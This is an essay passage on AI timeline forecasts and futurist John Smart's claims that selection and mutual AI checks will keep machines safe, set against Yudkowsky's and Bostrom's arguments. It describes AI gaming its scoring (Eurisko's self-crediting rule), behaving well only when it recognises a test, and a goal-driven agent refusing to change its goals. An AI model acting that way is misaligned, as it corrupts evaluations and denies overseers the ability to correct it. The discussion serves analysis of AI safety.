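### The forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts vary widely, but many are far earlier than 2060. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its writers all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

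The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts are partly about different events. AI could replace researchers, who work mostly at computers, years before it replaces people who do physical work. Full automation is probably closer to what Smart meant by autonomy, but Erdil's median for it is still ten years before Smart's era of strong autonomy and twenty years before his singularity.

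Smart now thinks that one part of the process has begun: recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. In the same essay, published in March 2026, he wrote that "we have now crossed a threshold", citing OpenAI's statement of 5 February that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex had debugged its own training and contributed to its own design.

That is evidence that a model can take part in the loop, but not that the loop sustains itself. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, with people still directing the work. An explosion would require each model's contribution to make the next model better at contributing, and Smart offers no figures on this.

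Smart doesn't revise the date of the singularity in the essay, but he writes that humanity has entered the "Symbiocene", the philosopher Glenn Albrecht's name for an era of cooperation with the natural world. Smart extends the term to include AI. This closely resembles the Symbiotic Age, which he had expected to begin in 2020. But the spiral placed self-directing and self-generating technology in the 2050s, so if he is right that self-improvement has already started, it began about 25 years early.

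## What Smart asked futurists to do, and whether the machines would be safe

Smart wanted futurists to do more than predict a date for the singularity. They usually describe several possible futures so that a government or company can prepare for more than one. Smart thought a large part of the future was inevitable, and that futurists should work out which part. He explained this in the Stanford talk, where he addressed some of the advice to futurists by name.

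### The inevitable and the changeable

Chou recorded four kinds of work on the future. Exploratory work describes possible futures. Consensus-driven work looks for the future the world prefers, and Smart's examples were NATO and the United Nations. Agenda-driven work promotes the future its author prefers. Research-predictive work separates the "inevitable" from the "changeable", and Smart considered it the critical kind for studying the singularity.

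Smart thought only "special subsets" of the future were extremely predictable, above all computing. He told futurists to watch science and technology because families, tribes and nations change much more slowly. In his view, the arrival of machine intelligence was inevitable, but people could choose the path to it and how it affected them.

Three of the six questions that closed the talk are about what people could choose. Smart asked what control they would have over "accelerating and ever more autonomous computation", which paths of technological development were better or worse, and how to promote "unity, balance, and accelerating compassion" during the transition. He also proposed that the Third World's curve was "largely ours to choose". Another of the questions was whether the singularity was coming at all, even though Smart treated it as inevitable.

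A forecaster who wrongly calls something inevitable discourages people from trying to change it. Smart's writing leaves some doubt about where machine intelligence belongs in this scheme. In the extract from *SINGULARITY WATCH*, he wrote that humankind "will allow" machines to go on learning if they become more useful and better integrated with society. The outcome then depends on a human decision. Smart may have predicted that decision correctly, but a prediction about what people will permit is less certain than a trend in the cost of computing.

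Smart's six action items for his listeners were to visit his website, sign up for his newsletter, join his institute, come to its conference, read a book by Kurzweil and send feedback. None of them was about control or safety. Those topics were meant for the conference, and in 2004 the Accelerating Change page included an invitation to discuss how to make "a better, safer, more empowering world".

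### Danger in *The Futurist*

Members of the World Future Society had just read a much darker account in their magazine, James John Bell's *Exploring the 'Singularity'* (June 2003). Readers can mistake it for Kurzweil's work because it draws on his forecasts and his website reprinted it. Bell accepted that technology was accelerating and worried about where it would lead.

He relied mainly on Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had published a warning in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons require large industries and often rare materials. Joy thought that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines out of atoms) would require neither, so knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. Some of the new technologies could also copy themselves, whereas nuclear bombs, as Bell put it, "did not sprout more bombs".

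Bell reports that Joy gave humanity a 30% to 50% chance of going extinct around 2030 under global capitalism and the current rate of progress. Joy added that this left out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". Bell doesn't explain how Joy arrived at the figure, so it is probably best to treat it as a measure of alarm.

Bell's examples were often military. He reported that by 2010 an unmanned aircraft, the X-45, would tell friends from foes and attack targets on its own. That is also a kind of autonomy, though Smart wrote much more about peace and justice than about weapons in his notes for the coming decades.

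Smart and Bell disagreed less than their tone suggests. The dangers Joy described come mainly from what companies, armies and individuals do with technology, which Smart would have counted as changeable. Smart also asked how societies could improve their "immune systems" as weapons grew more effective. But if the chance of extinction around 2030 was really 30–50%, a singularity in 2060 was far from inevitable.

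*The Futurist* returned to the subject in its March–April 2006 issue. In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Tucker (2006) introduced an article by Kurzweil, "Reinventing Humanity", and four commentaries on it, one of them by Smart. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He recommended investing heavily in defences against nanotechnology and banning a few especially dangerous capabilities.

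Smart's commentary is mostly friendly, but he thought Kurzweil too optimistic about improving human biology, which seemed to him "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended" to improve much. He added that by the time people could improve their bodies substantially, they would probably prefer what technology offered instead. He also repeated his point about prediction, calling it "demonstrably false" that nobody can predict computing trends, even though nobody yet knew how engineers would implement them.

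Smart ended by describing human beings as "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of the process. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without changing its equilibrium, and a selective one favours some products over others. By this analogy, people could influence how soon machine intelligence arrived and what kind it was, but they couldn't prevent it. Smart wanted them to investigate the process so that they could guide it "as wisely as possible".

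Another commentator, the sociologist Richard Eckersley, questioned whether such change is inevitable. About three-quarters of the young people in his surveys thought that science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. Kurzweil had written as if advancing technology were humanity's destiny, and Eckersley replied that "we have made no such decision". His objection applies to Smart as well. Smart could answer that nobody decided to invent agriculture either. That example shows that large changes can happen without a decision, but it doesn't show that people can't stop one they see coming.

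### Why Smart thought the machines would be safe

Smart expected safety to take effort. In the Stanford talk, he said that technological safety and oversight would probably be "one of our central concerns" around 2050. But he expected the machines of that time to be "increasingly more self-balancing" and to correct their own mistakes rapidly. He imagined that by 2060 there would be "highly ethically constrained" intelligences, and that people who moved their personalities into machines would at first be able to reverse the process. Chou's notes don't explain where the ethical constraints would come from.

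In *SINGULARITY WATCH*, Smart suggested another reason for optimism. He asked whether technological systems would "rapidly occupy entirely different niches" rather than compete with living things, and added that many people now suspected they would.

Two species in different niches can coexist because they need different things. Computers don't need food, but they do need electricity, minerals and space, which people need too. One species can also destroy another without competing for its food. Bell cited a prediction that human activity would wipe out up to a fifth of all species within 30 years, and many of those species were living where people wanted to farm, log or mine.

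In his 2026 essay, Smart gave the mechanism that the earlier notes lack. "In truth, we are domesticating our machines," he wrote, much as people domesticated animals. Developers retire AIs that are not "sufficiently symbiotic" if nobody can fix them. He argued that this doesn't require companies to be benevolent, because an AI that goes rogue or makes things up is useless to the network around it. He thought people were increasingly relying on AIs to audit other AIs for bias, hidden deception and resistance to manipulation.

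He also expected AIs to keep one another in check. Governments and large companies would run centralised systems, while individuals would control their own personal AIs. Millions of personal AIs would resist a central system that tried to take too much power, and the central systems would help detect and neutralise any personal AI that turned malicious. Smart compared this to an immune system and called the whole development "a source of comfort, not fear".

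The essay stays quite close to Smart's 2003 thinking. He now describes self-balancing as a contest between two kinds of AI and attributes the ethical constraints to selection. He still divides the future in the same way, calling versions of a coming network of trust and reputation "inevitable" and saying the only question is which next steps will best enable the transition.

His advice is more practical than it was at Stanford. He tells readers to support companies that are open about their work, and to consult at least two competing AIs before any high-stakes decision and pause if they disagree. That is sensible, but models that have learned from similar material may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. AIs that audit other AIs may also miss the same errors as the systems they check.

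### The case for designing good goals

Other writers of the time thought that good behaviour would not emerge by itself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated producing it as an engineering problem. He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that can make plans in the real world and that benefit people without harming them. He wanted designers to prepare for worse cases than they expected. A cautious engineer designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, even though a cautious forecast of the bridge's income would assume half the expected traffic. Similarly, a safety engineer should assume that an AI will improve quickly and be able to hide its intentions.

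Yudkowsky was particularly sceptical of evolving AI, the method Smart expected to produce machine intelligence. For example, a program might copy an AI many times, mutate the copies at random and keep those that play chess best. A mutation that damages the AI's concern for people but improves its chess would survive, because the program selects only for chess. With enough computing power, this process might produce a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky thought it would probably not be friendly and might have an instinct to protect only its pawns.

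He also retold a real case from Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their worth. One rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as one of the discoverers of valuable conjectures the program had already made. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, had to seal off part of the code so the rules couldn't alter it. Yudkowsky thought this would work for an early AI but not for one that could understand and rewrite itself.

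Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the argument its best-known example. He wrote that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives and that its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. He therefore called the choice of its top goal "of the utmost importance".

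Bostrom's reasoning about how goals persist is the most direct answer to Smart. An agent judges each option by its current goals, so it will normally refuse to change them, because doing so would make those goals less likely to be achieved. A friendly superintelligence would therefore stay friendly, but a paperclip maker would also keep its goal. Even if it were excellent at correcting its own mistakes, as Smart expected, it would count only wasted paperclips as mistakes. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clearly defined top goal, which humans and today's language models may not have.

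Bostrom thought that people would probably build superintelligence sooner or later if it was feasible. He thought the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers. Smart also expected superintelligence, but the two disagreed about how much people had to settle beforehand.

### Whether selection is working

People can select for good behaviour as well as for skill, so Yudkowsky's chess example doesn't refute the domestication argument. Dog breeders selected for good behaviour without understanding genes. But a breeder can usually see whether a dog bites, and the dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. An AI that can recognise a test might behave well only while someone is watching, and selection would then favour AIs that are good at passing tests.

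Safety also depends on what buyers reward. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology expert who wrote another of the 2006 commentaries, pointed out that corporations already used decision software that no manager understood. He thought they were a short step from systems that made more profitable decisions than the managers did. A company might keep such a system for its profits, whatever else the system did.

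Smart's 2026 essay describes selection as already under way, but it gives no figures on how often companies retire an AI for bad conduct. To check the claim, we would need several years of data on how AI systems behave and which ones people kept using. Even if behavior clearly improved, the cause could be careful design, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted, rather than discarding the worst versions.

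Selection needs variation, and a gap of nearly eighty times between the best and worst models is plenty. Published scores also let buyers avoid models that cheat. But the figures don't show that buyers do so, or that companies retire models for cheating. To show that, we would need scores over several years and data on which models people kept using. Comparing the two Google models can't establish a trend, since they may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

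The figures Smart does give concern the balance of power between AIs. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power behind small, local AIs is growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the large central platforms, and its projection that local AI will be the more capable of the two by 2031. That would make it harder for one company or government to dominate, but the figures don't measure how the AIs behave. A shift to local AI might even weaken selection, since many more people would have to notice a bad AI and retire it.

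Smart's system of checks would also have to catch nearly every dangerous AI. In 2001, Yudkowsky had already considered a world of many different AIs. He contrasted the comforting assumption that a seriously harmful act would need the support of most of them with the cautious assumption that a single unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. If the cautious assumption is right, the other AIs would have to stop the unfriendly one before it did the damage, but a biological immune system usually responds only after an infection has begun.
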